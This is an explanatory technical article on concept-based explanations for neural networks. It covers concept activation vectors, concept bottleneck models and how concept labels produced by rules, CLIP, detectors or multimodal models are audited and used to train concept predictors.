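# Transferring concept-based explanations from automatically labelled data to unlabelled inputs

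## What concept-based explanations are and what it means for them to carry over

A concept-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output in terms of concepts, which are properties that people can name and recognise in an input, such as "striped" or "suspicious payment". The idea comes from explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that tries to make the behaviour of neural networks understandable. Older methods in that field assign an importance to each pixel of a photograph or each column of a table. Kumar and Ahuja point out in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) that the resulting heat map shows which region influences the output, but not what the model recognises there.

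Finding a concept usually requires examples labelled with it. Such labels are scarce, so rules and other models now supply many of them, and developers then apply the explanations to inputs that have no concept labels. "Holding" on those inputs can mean several things, and an explanation can hold in one sense but not in another.

A person can recognise a bird species by its "yellow belly" or "black crown", while a network that names the species in a photograph works with long lists of unnamed numbers. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) start from a case like this in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. Wilson's warbler, a small North American songbird, is yellow underneath, and the male has a black cap. An explanation of the output "Wilson's warbler" might then consist of these two concepts, each with a score for how strongly it is present and a weight for how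 much it matters.

### From activations to a concept activation vector

A neural network processes a photograph in layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, its activations. If a layer has *m* units, its activations on a photograph *x* form a point *a(x)* in a space of *m* dimensions. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced what became the standard way to locate a concept in that space. An analyst collects photographs of birds with yellow bellies and a second set of random photographs, runs both through the network and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier then learns weights *w* and an offset *b* such that *w · a(x) + b* is positive for the yellow-bellied birds and negative for the rest. The vector *w* is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets and points towards the yellow-bellied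 side. Scaled to length one, it is called the concept activation vector, or CAV, and written *v*. The method requires few examples (Kim and colleagues used as few as 30 pictures from a search engine for some concepts), and they can come from outside the network's training data.

The classifier gives a concept score for any new photograph. It does not show whether the network uses the concept, and for that Kim and colleagues devised a test called TCAV, "testing with CAVs". Let *s(a(x))* be the network's score for "Wilson's warbler", computed from the activations at the chosen layer. The sensitivity of that score to the concept is the directional derivative

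S(x) = ∇s(a(x)) · v,

the rate at which the warbler score rises as the activations move a small step along the CAV. The TCAV score is the share of warbler photographs for which S(x) is positive. If 90 out of 100 have a positive sensitivity, the score is 0.9. Only the sign counts, so a strong influence and a barely measurable one contribute equally.

Any two sets of pictures yield some CAV, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the CAV many times, typically 500, against different random photographs, and keep the concept only if the TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5.

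TCAV makes two assumptions here. The first is that a direction learned on one set of images keeps its meaning on another, which TCAV already needs because the warbler photographs in the test have no concept labels. The second is that a flat boundary can separate examples of the concept from other examples. Crabbé and van der Schaar explain in *Concept Activation Regions* that this second assumption can fail because networks are trained to separate classes, not concepts. A network may distinguish tigers, zebras, lions and cows perfectly well while tigers and zebras form two distant clusters that no single flat boundary separates from the lions and cows. "Striped" then has no good CAV, although the network distinguishes every striped animal from every plain one.

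### Models that compute their output from concepts

A CAV is added to a network that has already been trained. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, build the concepts into the model instead. In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), a concept predictor *g* maps the photograph to concept scores, and a second function *f* maps those scores to a species. The photograph therefore affects the output only through the scores.

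That arrangement lets a person intervene by correcting the predicted concepts. A birdwatcher who sees that the crown is olive, not black, can overwrite the "black crown" score and have the model recompute the species. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections on knee X-rays, where the concepts were ten clinical signs such as bone spurs and the output was a severity grade from 0 to 3. Replacing two of the ten predicted concepts with a radiologist's values reduced the root-mean-square error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

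They also compared three ways of training the two parts:

- Independent training fits *g* on photographs with concept labels and fits *f* on the true concept labels. The two parts meet only when the model is in use.
- Sequential training fits *g* first, then fits *f* on the scores that *g* produces.
- Joint training fits both at once, minimising the species loss plus λ times the concept loss, where λ sets how much the concepts count.

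On CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, the species error was 24.0% with independent training, 24.3% with sequential and 19.9% with joint, compared with 17.3% for an ordinary network without a bottleneck. Joint training does better than the other two because the species loss can reshape the concepts, but this can also change what the concept scores mean. In one X-ray model with a very small λ, the scores no longer meant what their names suggested, and inserting the *true* concept values made the predictions slightly worse. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning, but *f* is then applied to noisy predicted scores that were not in its training data, a mismatch that sequential training removes. Leakage means that concept scores carry information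 about the answer that is not part of the concept's meaning, as when a "yellow belly" score also encodes the species.

A CBM needs concept labels for its training inputs, which most data sets lack. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) avoided this requirement by starting with a trained network, which they kept frozen. They learn one CAV per concept, from 50 pairs of images each, and project the network's activations onto every CAV to get the concept scores. A sparse linear classifier then predicts the class from those scores. The concept images can come from another data set. For a network that detects malignant skin lesions, they took eight concepts from a separate dermatology collection. The resulting post-hoc CBM had an area under the ROC curve of 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network (chance is 0.5). They also showed that concepts can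 be learned without example images, because CLIP, a vision-language model (VLM) that places images and text in a common space, can turn the word "stripes" directly into a concept vector.

A post-hoc CBM is still a new model. Its concept weights describe how the CBM reaches an output, and they explain the original network only to the extent that the two models agree.

### The labels and the three data sets

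Gold labels are concept labels from a competent person, and collecting them takes more work as the number of concepts or inputs grows. CUB has 312 attributes per photograph, or about 3.7 million judgements in total. Labels from people are not always gold, however. A single crowd worker labelled each CUB photograph, and the results were noisy enough that Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote per species, giving every bird of a species the same concepts. If most photographs of Wilson's warbler show males, a female with an olive crown is labelled "black crown". *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that the species-level labels agree with the per-photograph ones on only about 82% of image–concept pairs.

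In commercial settings, concept labels are often missing simply because systems have no place to record them. Payment systems, for example, routinely store whether a transaction turned out to be fraudulent, so they accumulate millions of labels for the decision, but few can record why an analyst found a transaction suspicious. *Weakly Supervised Multi-task Learning for Concept-based Explainability* (Belém, Balayan and colleagues, 2021), which studies fraud detection for online payments, instead derives concept labels from a company's old rules. A rule that fires when a customer has tried several different cards in a week maps naturally onto the concepts "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment", and a few such mappings can label millions of transactions at once.

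Automatic labels come from rules, VLMs or language models, none of which can replace an expert without drawbacks. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) reports that VLM labels can differ considerably from expert annotations, depending on the task.

There are therefore usually three sets of inputs. The concept predictor learns from the source data, a large set with automatic labels. In the fraud case, this set held about 4.8 million transactions. The gold set is a smaller set with human concept labels. Belém and colleagues had about 1,300 such transactions and used 842 of them for training. The target inputs need explaining but have no concept labels. Examples are next month's payments, or photographs from a nature reserve that has just installed cameras.

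Errors can enter between any two of these. The automatic labels may disagree with gold labels on the same inputs, and the target inputs may look different from the source data even if every source label is right. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat the two problems separately because they arise from different shortcuts. Borrowing a labelled data set from elsewhere risks inputs that look different, while having a VLM label the task's own images risks systematic labelling errors. The origin of the gold set also matters, because gold labels on source photographs test the concept predictor only on those photographs, and it may still fail on images from the cameras in the new reserve.

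### Three questions inside the word "generalise"

A claim that a concept-based explanation generalises to the target inputs may be about detection (whether the concept is present when its score is high), dependence (whether the model's output depends on the concept) or sufficiency (whether the listed concepts account for the output). Whether any of these claims is true depends on the population of inputs. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines every error as an average over a stated distribution of inputs, so a guarantee computed on one data set holds only for that data set.

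**Concept correctness** is the match between predicted concepts and gold labels. Suppose a CBM identifies Wilson's warbler from "yellow belly" and "black crown", but its crown score also responds to dark foliage behind the head. It therefore gives a high crown score to a female with an olive crown in front of a shaded hedge. The output depends on this score and is fully determined by the two concept scores. The species is correct, and the only error is the claim that the crown is black.

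In an extreme case of this failure, Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced learned concepts with random directions in activation space, which have no meaning, and still obtained competitive accuracy. With enough random directions, the final classifier can recover most of the information in the activations. High task accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a "yellow belly" score is related to bellies. Changes in image quality can also change the scores. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) reports that severe image corruption changes the top-ranked concept in 82–91% of ImageNet photographs, on average, across three models. A user would then get a different leading reason for the same object. The paper compares these results with each model's own scores on the clean images, not with gold labels, so it measures instability more directly than error.

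**Faithfulness** is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. Suppose an ordinary network separates Wilson's warbler from its relatives by the crown alone. Linear classifiers on its activations detect both the yellow belly and the black crown without error, and the two scores together are enough to reproduce the network's outputs. An explanation that gives the yellow belly as the reason is still wrong, because changing the belly would not change the output. Koh and colleagues raise this objection to reading concepts out of trained networks, since even an accurate readout does not show whether the concept affects the prediction. The sensitivity S(x) can also differ between photographs, so a concept that affects the output on the source data may have no effect on the target inputs.

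A CBM avoids much of this difficulty because it computes its output only from the concept scores. Some variants also use information that the scores don't contain. Concept embedding models, for example, pass a whole vector per concept to the final step but show the user a single score for each. Saralajew and colleagues found that the displayed scores were not enough to reconstruct these models' predictions on CUB.

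**Completeness** is the degree to which the model's predictions can be recovered from the concept scores alone. The male American goldfinch in summer has a yellow belly and a black cap, like Wilson's warbler, so a network that distinguishes the two must use something more, perhaps the goldfinch's thick, conical beak. If an explanation lists only belly and crown, both concepts can be correctly detected and influence the output, but nobody could tell from them which of the two species the network will predict. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, give a more extreme example, in which the output is 1 when an odd number of concepts are present, and each concept independently has a 50% chance of being present. Someone who knows all the concepts but one can predict the output no better than chance. Yuksekgonul and colleagues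 seem to have found a milder form of incompleteness on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0% when predictions had to be made from 170 general visual concepts. They suspected that the concepts were too coarse for the finer classes.

The literature does not use these terms consistently, especially "faithful". Schmalwasser and colleagues define a faithful concept predictor as one that recovers the true concepts on the task's own data, which is concept correctness, and they note that others use the word differently. Kumar and Ahuja use it to mean that the explanation represents the model's internal computation. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) uses it similarly and measures how much the output changes when the hidden activations change along the concept. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept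 Bottleneck Models* (2026), inaccurate detection and leakage both count as failures of faithfulness. *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (2021) uses the word for predictive performance from the concepts alone, which is close to completeness. A method that one of these papers calls faithful may therefore have passed a test that is irrelevant to another's definition. From here on, "faithfulness" refers only to the match between an explanation and the model's computation. A detector that accurately identifies a concept such as a yellow belly is called "correct", whatever term its developers use.

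## Getting concept labels without human annotators

To label data automatically, a developer first chooses which concepts to label, then picks a labeller, the rule or model that determines whether each concept is present in each input. The order matters because no labeller can produce sensible labels for a concept that the inputs cannot show.

### Where the concept list comes from

Experts can write the list of concepts themselves. In *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge*, Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) worked with fraud analysts to list the patterns that analysts look for when reviewing an online payment. Narrow concepts such as "malformed address" and "malformed name" belong to a broader one, "suspicious billing shipping", and the list also includes signs of an honest buyer, such as "good customer history". Analysts already think in these terms and can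 later supply gold labels for the same list. Writing it takes their time, though, and they may leave out a concept that would help a network.

For images, developers now often have a language model write the list of concepts. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) publish a complete method in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, much of which comes from an earlier method called label-free CBM. For each class, they ask GPT-3.5 which features identify it, what people commonly see around it and which broader categories it belongs to. Each prompt starts with worked examples. The example of what people see around a tench, a freshwater fish, includes a pond, a net and bait, so the prompt encourages GPT-3.5 to list concepts that are not properties of the fish. A pond helps identify a tench in an angler's photographs but not in photographs taken at a fishmonger's.

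Shi and colleagues then drop every concept longer than 30 characters. They use text encoders to turn the remaining phrases into vectors and compare these by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. They remove a concept if its similarity to any class name exceeds 0.85, because "golden fish" would not help a user understand the label "goldfish". They also remove it if its similarity to a concept already on the list exceeds 0.9. On CIFAR-100, GPT-3.5 generated about 26 concepts per class, of which about 17 remained after filtering.

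The resulting concepts depend heavily on chance. When Shi and colleagues generated the CIFAR-100 list five times, any two versions shared on average only 48% of their combined concepts, even with near-synonyms counted as matches. Two developers who follow the same method could therefore give users different reasons for the same prediction.

None of these filters checks whether a camera could capture the concept. Debole and colleagues found "a loud, harsh cry" and "a Mohs hardness of 10" in published concept lists for bird photographs. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, tried to remove such entries with an object detector, keeping a concept only if the detector located it in at least one training image. Their filtered bird list still contained "a loud caw" and "a trackpad or mouse", so the detector must have confidently located a sound in an image. A person can read a few hundred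 concepts in an hour or two and would catch most of these errors.

### Discovering concepts first and naming them afterwards

A list of concepts written in advance may also omit some that the network has learned. Discovery methods start from the network instead. Ghorbani and colleagues introduced one such method, automatic concept-based explanations (ACE), in 2019. ACE cuts photographs of one class into patches of several sizes, runs the patches through the network and groups those with similar activations. One group might contain only striped fur. ACE doesn't name the groups, so a person has to look at the patches in each group and choose a name for it.

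Later methods mostly use a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rebuild the activations *a* of the first from a hidden layer *h*. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ‖h‖₁,

where *â* is the rebuilt version and λ sets the penalty on activity in *h*. The penalty pushes most hidden units to zero on any given image, and the hope is that each unit that remains active responds to one recognisable thing. Discover-then-Name, a 2024 method, trains such an autoencoder on CLIP's activations and names each unit after the word whose CLIP text vector lies nearest to the unit's own direction. This costs almost nothing, but it works only for CLIP and can attach odd words. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, show its explanation for a photograph of a great grey shrike, in which the leading concepts include "kramer",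 "field" and "flea".

De Santis and colleagues use GPT-4.1 to name each unit. They give it ten images that strongly activate the unit, with the responsible regions highlighted, and ten that do not activate it. Five of the inactive images are random and five look as similar as possible to the active ones, so that a vague name such as "small bird" will not separate the groups. The prompt forbids class names. They then merge names with a cosine similarity above 0.98 into one concept, which left 278 concepts for the CUB birds. The highlighting sometimes misled GPT-4.1, which seems to have described the colour of the skin around the mole for some skin-lesion units.

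A name is a hypothesis about what a unit responds to, and *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) tests it. GPT-4.1 receives only the name and predicts which of up to 200 new images activate the unit. The predictions are scored with F1, which combines precision (the share of chosen images that activate the unit) and recall (the share of activating images that were chosen). Guessing yields 50%. With the best settings, the names scored about 67% on synthetic faces, 70% on tissue slides and 71% on satellite images. These scores are better than chance but far too low for a user to rely on the names.

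The naming step is probably not the main problem. When Meissen and colleagues used directions trained on known facial attributes, the generated names scored 85 to 88%, compared with 88% for the true names. Many discovered units may not correspond to anything with a short name. The choice of example images also matters. On the tissue slides, a unit for pale staining responded most strongly to empty slides, and naming units from their most extreme images lowered the score from about 70% to 64%.

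Once De Santis and colleagues have a name for a unit's concept, they sensibly have GPT-4.1 label images for that concept instead of using the unit's activity as the label.

### Four kinds of labeller

**Expert rules** suit tabular data, where a company may have accumulated hundreds of them. Balayan and colleagues drew up about 300 links between fraud rules and concepts under the supervision of fraud specialists. Suppose a payment triggers two rules:

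| Rule that fires | Concepts it maps to |
|---|---|
| The order contains risky product styles | Suspicious items |
| The user tried several different cards last week | Suspicious customer, suspicious payment |

The payment receives all three labels, and every other concept counts as absent. In this way a few hundred links labelled 9.3 million payments.

Rule-based labels are predictably biased towards fraud. The rules were written to catch it, so few of them correspond to "good customer history" or "all details match", and the labels are poorest for legitimate payments, which made up about 98% of the total. A rule can also fire for an innocent reason, such as a customer's bank having just replaced two cards, and it will do so for every customer in that position.

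**Image–text similarity** is the cheapest option for photographs. CLIP turns the image *x* into one vector and the concept's description *t* into another, and the label is their cosine similarity,

c = cos(E_image(x), E_text(t)).

CLIP's score for a concept has no natural cut-off between "present" and "absent", so a developer must either set a threshold for each concept or train on the raw scores. CLIP also summarises the whole image in a single vector, so a bird with yellow wings may score high for "yellow belly" because the picture contains both something yellow and a belly. Srivastava and colleagues add that the scores pick up information unrelated to the concept because CLIP's image and text vectors do not line up perfectly.

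**An open-vocabulary detector** such as Grounding DINO takes an image and a set of phrases and returns boxes, each with a phrase and a confidence value. Srivastava and colleagues delete the boxes below a confidence threshold and label a concept as present if at least one box for it remains. Unlike a yes-or-no label, the box also shows where the evidence is, which can matter. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on image-level labels correctly reported a cat's "leg", but its strongest evidence came from the background.

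Detectors can find objects but are largely insensitive to what those objects are doing. Shi and colleagues paired true phrases with false ones about the same objects, such as "dog jumping to catch a frisbee" and "dog resting beside a frisbee". The detector OWLv2 accepted the false phrase in 97% of 236 pairs, while GPT-4o did so in 19%. GPT-4o had an advantage because it had helped write the phrases, but it was not given the captions they were based on when it judged the images. Detectors are therefore unsuitable for labelling concepts such as "perched" or "feeding young".

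To save time, both Srivastava and colleagues and Shi and colleagues run the detector only for the concepts listed for the image's own class, and label all other concepts absent without checking. Shi and colleagues had people review a sample of unchecked concepts that the trained model scored highly, and 73% were present. They recommend treating such concepts as unknown.

The shortcut can also make concept labels reveal the species, because a label that can be positive for only one species is close to being a label for that species. De Santis and colleagues showed this by replacing the concepts with nonsense phrases such as "bird pizza", while keeping each phrase on the list of particular species. The resulting CBM matched the ordinary network's accuracy on CUB while using only one or two "concepts" per prediction. Accuracy fell sharply when they had the detector check every image for every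 phrase.

**A multimodal model** can answer a question about an image, just as a language model can answer one about a text. Debole and colleagues asked LLaVA, an open model, whether each image contained the concept and told it to reply only "Yes" or "No". If the model still gave no usable answer after a follow-up, they recorded the concept as absent. Such a model can label actions and relations, and developers can word the question as specifically as they like.

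The model can also answer from general knowledge instead of the picture. The prompt in that study began by naming the image's class. A model told that the image shows a Wilson's warbler can say "yes" to "black crown" without inspecting the crown. It will then label the olive-crowned female as black-crowned, the same error that comes from labelling by species.

### The 2025 comparison

Debole and colleagues compared three of these labellers against human labels on three data sets, giving all three the same concept list within each data set. Shapes3D contains computer-generated scenes of one object in a room, with 42 concepts for colour, size and shape. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, for which they used 39 concepts such as "eyeglasses" and "wavy hair". For CUB, the concepts were 112 bird attributes. The table gives precision and then recall, averaged over the concepts.

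| Labeller | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

The ranking changes from column to column, so a labeller's results on one data set are a poor guide to its results on another. The labels were worst on Shapes3D, although it looks like the easiest task. Each scene has one of ten floor colours, ten wall colours, ten object colours, eight sizes and four shapes. If all values are equally common, random guessing achieves a precision of about 12%, and LLaVA's 13% is hardly better. Grounding DINO found 64% of the concepts that were present, but produced more than four false positives for every true positive. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial images are too unlike the photographs in the models' training data, since the models can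 surely recognise red in other images.

On CelebA, the best labeller reached a little over two thirds agreement. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from subjective concepts such as "attractive", "big nose" and "young", on which two people would not always agree either.

CLIP's figures somewhat overstate how well it would work for a developer without any labels. Debole and colleagues obtained yes/no labels by training a separate classifier for each concept on CLIP's image vectors, whereas such a developer would have only the raw similarities.

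The CUB results deserve more suspicion than they usually get. The 112-attribute version of CUB normally carries species-level labels. Saralajew and colleagues question what near-perfect agreement with such labels means, since even a labeller that reproduced the per-photograph annotations perfectly would often disagree with the species-level ones. A precision of 97% is therefore hard to reach from the photograph alone and suggests that the species influenced the automatic labels. LLaVA's prompt named the species. The usual Grounding DINO procedure checks only for the concepts listed for the species, and if the comparison kept that step, much of the agreement would come from the list rather than from what the detector found in the photograph.

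### Measurements with newer models

All three labellers are now old. Debole and colleagues chose a small version of LLaVA for efficiency and noted that larger models might do better. Researchers have been slow to replace these labellers. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) still compares against models that take their labels from CLIP, and again finds those models less accurate than models with expert labels.

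De Santis and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 293 CUB attributes, with 25 randomly chosen photographs for each. They arranged the photographs in a grid and asked for all 25 answers at once. Given only the concept's name, GPT-4.1 agreed with the human labels on 65.9% of the photographs. Adding a second grid with 25 positive examples raised agreement to 69.5%, and showing the photographs one at a time raised it to 74.0%.

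GPT-4.1's accuracy of 74% is not directly comparable with Grounding DINO's much higher score on the same birds, because Grounding DINO was tested against species-level labels. GPT-4.1 was tested against noisier per-photograph labels, for which crowd workers had to tell a "red belly" from a "rufous" one. Its true accuracy is probably higher than 74%, but measuring how much higher would require better gold labels. The gains of about four points from each prompt change are more trustworthy than the absolute accuracy, because label noise affects all the conditions alike.

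The positive examples can come from an automatic source, since GPT-4.1 seems to rely more on the concept's name than on the pictures. De Santis and colleagues replaced 5 of the 25 examples with images of a different concept and checked whether GPT-4.1 mistook that concept for the target. Its false-positive rate was 23.2% for images of the other concept and 19.8% for ordinary negatives, a difference that could be due to chance.

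Switching from GPT-4.1 to an open model, InternVL3.5, lowered the quality. The names became more generic and many merged, leaving 195 bird concepts instead of 278. The trained concept predictors also matched InternVL3.5's labels less well than the earlier predictors had matched GPT-4.1's.

Newer models have overtaken GPT-4.1, but measurements of how well the strongest ones label concepts seem to be scarce. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested vision more broadly, using intuitive visual questions on 25 multimodal models. The best, GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 93.1% for people. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports consistent weaknesses, including in counting and reading text, on 2,876 questions that people find easy. These scores can't be converted into an error rate for a much plainer question like "yellow belly", but they suggest that a developer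 should not assume a labeller is right about "three wing bars" just because people can see them easily.

### Choosing a labeller

Published results can help narrow the choice of labeller, but one that did well on birds may fail on factory parts. The developer therefore needs a small audit on the task's own inputs. For each concept, an expert labels a sample by judging what is visible in each image, without seeing the automatic labels or the class name. The audit should score each concept separately, because an average can hide a few concepts on which the labeller is useless.

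Accuracy is a poor measure of labelling quality for rare concepts. Suppose 500 of 10,000 photographs show a concept, and a labeller finds 400 of them but wrongly marks 20% of the 9,500 that don't, roughly GPT-4.1's false-positive rate on CUB. That makes 1,900 false labels, so the precision is only 17% even though the recall is 80%. The accuracy is also 80%, while a labeller that always answered "absent" would have an accuracy of 95%.

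Precision or recall alone can also mislead. *VLMs for Videogame Data Annotation* (2026) warns that when the data are unbalanced, a model that gives the same answer for every frame can score high on one of the two. Checking how often the labeller marks a concept as present reveals this problem.

Precision and recall have to be estimated from different samples. For precision, the expert checks inputs that the labeller marked as positive. If 40 out of 50 are right, the estimate is 80%, give or take about 11 percentage points. Recall is harder to estimate because missed positives can be rare among the inputs labelled negative. In the example above, 100 of the 7,700 photographs labelled negative are missed positives, so a random check of 100 negatives would find only one or two. The expert can estimate recall more efficiently by collecting known positives independently of the labeller and counting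 how many the labeller marks as positive.

Having another model choose which labels experts review saves effort, but the experts can then find errors only in the labels it selects. For *Nereus* (2026), a collection of underwater images with VLM-written labels, GPT-4o rated the test annotations on a ten-point scale, and specialists reviewed the 63 objects that scored below 8. They corrected 43 of 934 attributes, or 4.6%. If GPT-4o tends to miss the same errors as the labelling VLM, it may have given the worst mistakes high ratings, so specialists never saw them. Those mistakes are the most dangerous because a concept predictor can learn a consistent error as if it were part of the concept.

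When machine and human labels disagree, the machine is not always wrong. *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?* (2026) examines images in which several VLMs reported an attribute such as hair colour but the human annotators did not. It checks whether the annotators had marked other attributes of a person in the same image, because if a person is visible, their hair colour usually is too. An expert should recheck such cases before the audit counts them as errors.

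Developers often choose between labellers of similar quality by cost. De Santis and colleagues paid about $0.14 per concept to have GPT-4.1 label around 1,000 images in grids, or $370 for the 2,648 concepts they used on ImageNet. Showing each image separately would have cost $9,250 and taken months instead of days. Running Grounding DINO on every ImageNet image for every concept would have taken about 300 days on one graphics processor. Putting several questions into one prompt also saves money, but in the videogame study it generally lowered F1. A developer can label cheaply first, audit the labels, and pay for prompts with one image and one question only for the concepts that fail.

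## Training a concept predictor on automatic labels

Developers train a concept predictor to predict the automatic labels, usually from the activations of a network that already performs the task. A good labeller could instead judge every new input, but this would be slow and expensive with a large multimodal model, and in a payment system some of the information behind a label arrives only after the decision. The labels would also describe only the input, while an explanation has to connect a concept to a particular model's output.

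Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM use the concept predictor to build a new classifier that computes its output from concepts. LG-CAV and ConceptDistil explain an existing model without changing it.

### Label-free CBM: matching CLIP's scores

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) start with a frozen network, the task's training images and a concept list from GPT-3. The network turns an image *x* into activations *a(x)*. CLIP scores every training image against every concept. They remove any concept whose five highest scores average below a cut-off, because it probably appears in none of the images.

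They then learn a matrix *W_c* with one row per concept, so that the concept scores for an image are *W_c a(x)*. For a single concept, let *q* be the scores that its row gives to the training images and *p* CLIP's scores for the same images, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training maximises

sim(q, p) = (q³ · p³) / (‖q³‖ ‖p³‖),

where the cube applies to each entry. Because this is a cosine similarity, only the pattern of scores matters, so the developer needs no threshold. Cubing gives the extreme images most of the influence: a score of 3 becomes 27, while a score of 0.5 becomes 0.125. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this choice on the output units of an ImageNet classifier, each of which stands for a known class. With ImageNet validation images, the cubed similarity matched 87% of the units to the right class name, compared with 16% for a plain cosine.

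After training, they drop every concept whose similarity on held-out images is below 0.45, a cutoff they chose by hand. This removes concepts that the network's activations cannot express. It cannot detect CLIP's own mistakes, such as confusing yellow wings with a yellow belly, because a row of *W_c* that copies those mistakes will easily exceed the cutoff.

The last step fits a linear classifier *W_F* from the concept scores to the classes, using the ordinary class labels. Its loss is the cross-entropy plus a penalty,

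λ [ (1 − α) ½‖W_F‖² + α‖W_F‖₁ ],

with α = 0.99. The second term pushes most weights to exactly zero, and Oikarinen and colleagues set λ so that 25 to 35 weights per class remain. The output is a class together with the contribution of each concept, which is its weight times its standardised score. For a photograph of a red-headed woodpecker, the largest contribution came from "a red head". A concept can also contribute by being absent, and the explanation then lists it as "NOT a rosy breast".

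The resulting models were 74.3% accurate on CUB and 72.0% on ImageNet, compared with 76.7% and 76.1% for the original networks. The ImageNet model had 4,505 concepts. Training took at most 20 hours on one GPU. Users can also correct the model. When it mistook a strainer for a poke bonnet, a type of hat, setting the score for "a hat" to zero produced the right answer. Oikarinen and colleagues also edited ten weights of the ImageNet classifier by hand, which corrected 38 validation predictions but introduced 17 new errors.

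They recommend other methods for specialised fields such as medicine, where CLIP is weaker and real concept labels may exist.

A more basic problem is that both steps are linear. Applying *W_c* and then *W_F* is the same as applying the matrix *W_F W_c*, so a classifier with enough concepts can behave like an ordinary linear classifier on the activations, whatever the concepts are called. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) obtained more than 85% accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet with random strings of letters as concepts, and again with terms from Roman law. Keeping only a few weights per class limits this effect.

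Tapli and colleagues replace *W_c* with a small network with a non-linear step between two layers, and train it with a squared-error loss to reproduce the VLM's scores. The two stages can then no longer be combined into one matrix, so accuracy depends more on the choice of concepts. However, the targets still come from the VLM, so the scores can't be more trustworthy than before.

### VLG-CBM: training on a detector's boxes

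Srivastava and colleagues' VLG-CBM replaces CLIP's graded scores with yes/no labels. The inputs are again a frozen network and the task's training images, but each target is a label *o* from Grounding DINO's boxes, 1 for present and 0 for absent, with the confidence threshold set at 0.15. The concept predictor outputs a probability *p* for each concept, and training minimises the binary cross-entropy,

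−[ o log p + (1 − o) log(1 − p) ],

averaged over images and concepts. Because most concepts are absent from most images, Srivastava and colleagues scale the loss to compensate for the shortage of positive examples. They then freeze the concept predictor and fit a sparse classifier, as in label-free CBM.

They also create extra training images by cropping each photograph to a randomly chosen box and labelling only that box's concept as present. A predictor trained this way should learn to recognise a yellow belly from the belly alone. However, the crop may also show a streaked breast, which the new labels wrongly mark as absent. On CUB, cropping 20% of the time raised species accuracy negligibly, from 75.73% to 75.83%, while cropping every image lowered it to 72.29%. These figures don't show whether cropping improved the concept scores.

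When each class could use only about five concepts on average, VLG-CBM reached 75.8% accuracy on CUB and 73.2% on ImageNet, compared with 53.5% and 60.3% for label-free CBM. The CUB result is less impressive because a layer of random directions reached 68.9% under the same limit. The network it was applied to had already learned to distinguish these 200 species.

The explanations give better evidence of an improvement. On CUB, 23% of label-free CBM's top five reasons cited the absence of a concept, compared with 0.6% of VLG-CBM's. A user probably learns more from "yellow head" than from "NOT a red crest". Crowd workers who compared the two models' explanations slightly preferred VLG-CBM's, with an average rating of 3.33 on a five-point scale where 3 meant no preference.

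### Tying a concept to a region of the image

VLG-CBM's main loss does not use the location of a detector's box, so the predictor can achieve a low loss by responding to anything that tends to appear with the concept. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, found that the concepts behind VLG-CBM's decisions were usually present in the image, but that the predictor often relied on the wrong region. Label-free CBM's locations were better, but more of its concepts were absent from the image.

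Yan and colleagues found much the same pattern in 2026 when they trained both methods on the same CLIP network. Each cell of the table gives the mean average precision, which is high when images that show a concept rank above those that do not, followed by the share of concepts located correctly. The last column shows Yan and colleagues' own model, which they trained with human concept labels and outlined regions, so it indicates what much better supervision can achieve.

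| Data set | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM | Trained with regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 18.2 / 34.3 | 19.5 / 22.4 | 32.1 / 98.4 |
| FunnyBirds (synthetic birds) | 22.9 / 66.5 | 89.0 / 61.8 | 99.3 / 99.4 |
| Pascal-Part (object parts) | 41.5 / 57.6 | 81.0 / 56.5 | 90.2 / 89.7 |
| PACO-LVIS (object parts) | 10.7 / 55.5 | 37.0 / 30.3 | 88.4 / 83.2 |
| MonuMAI (monuments) | 21.3 / 63.8 | 39.9 / 44.7 | 80.8 / 91.0 |
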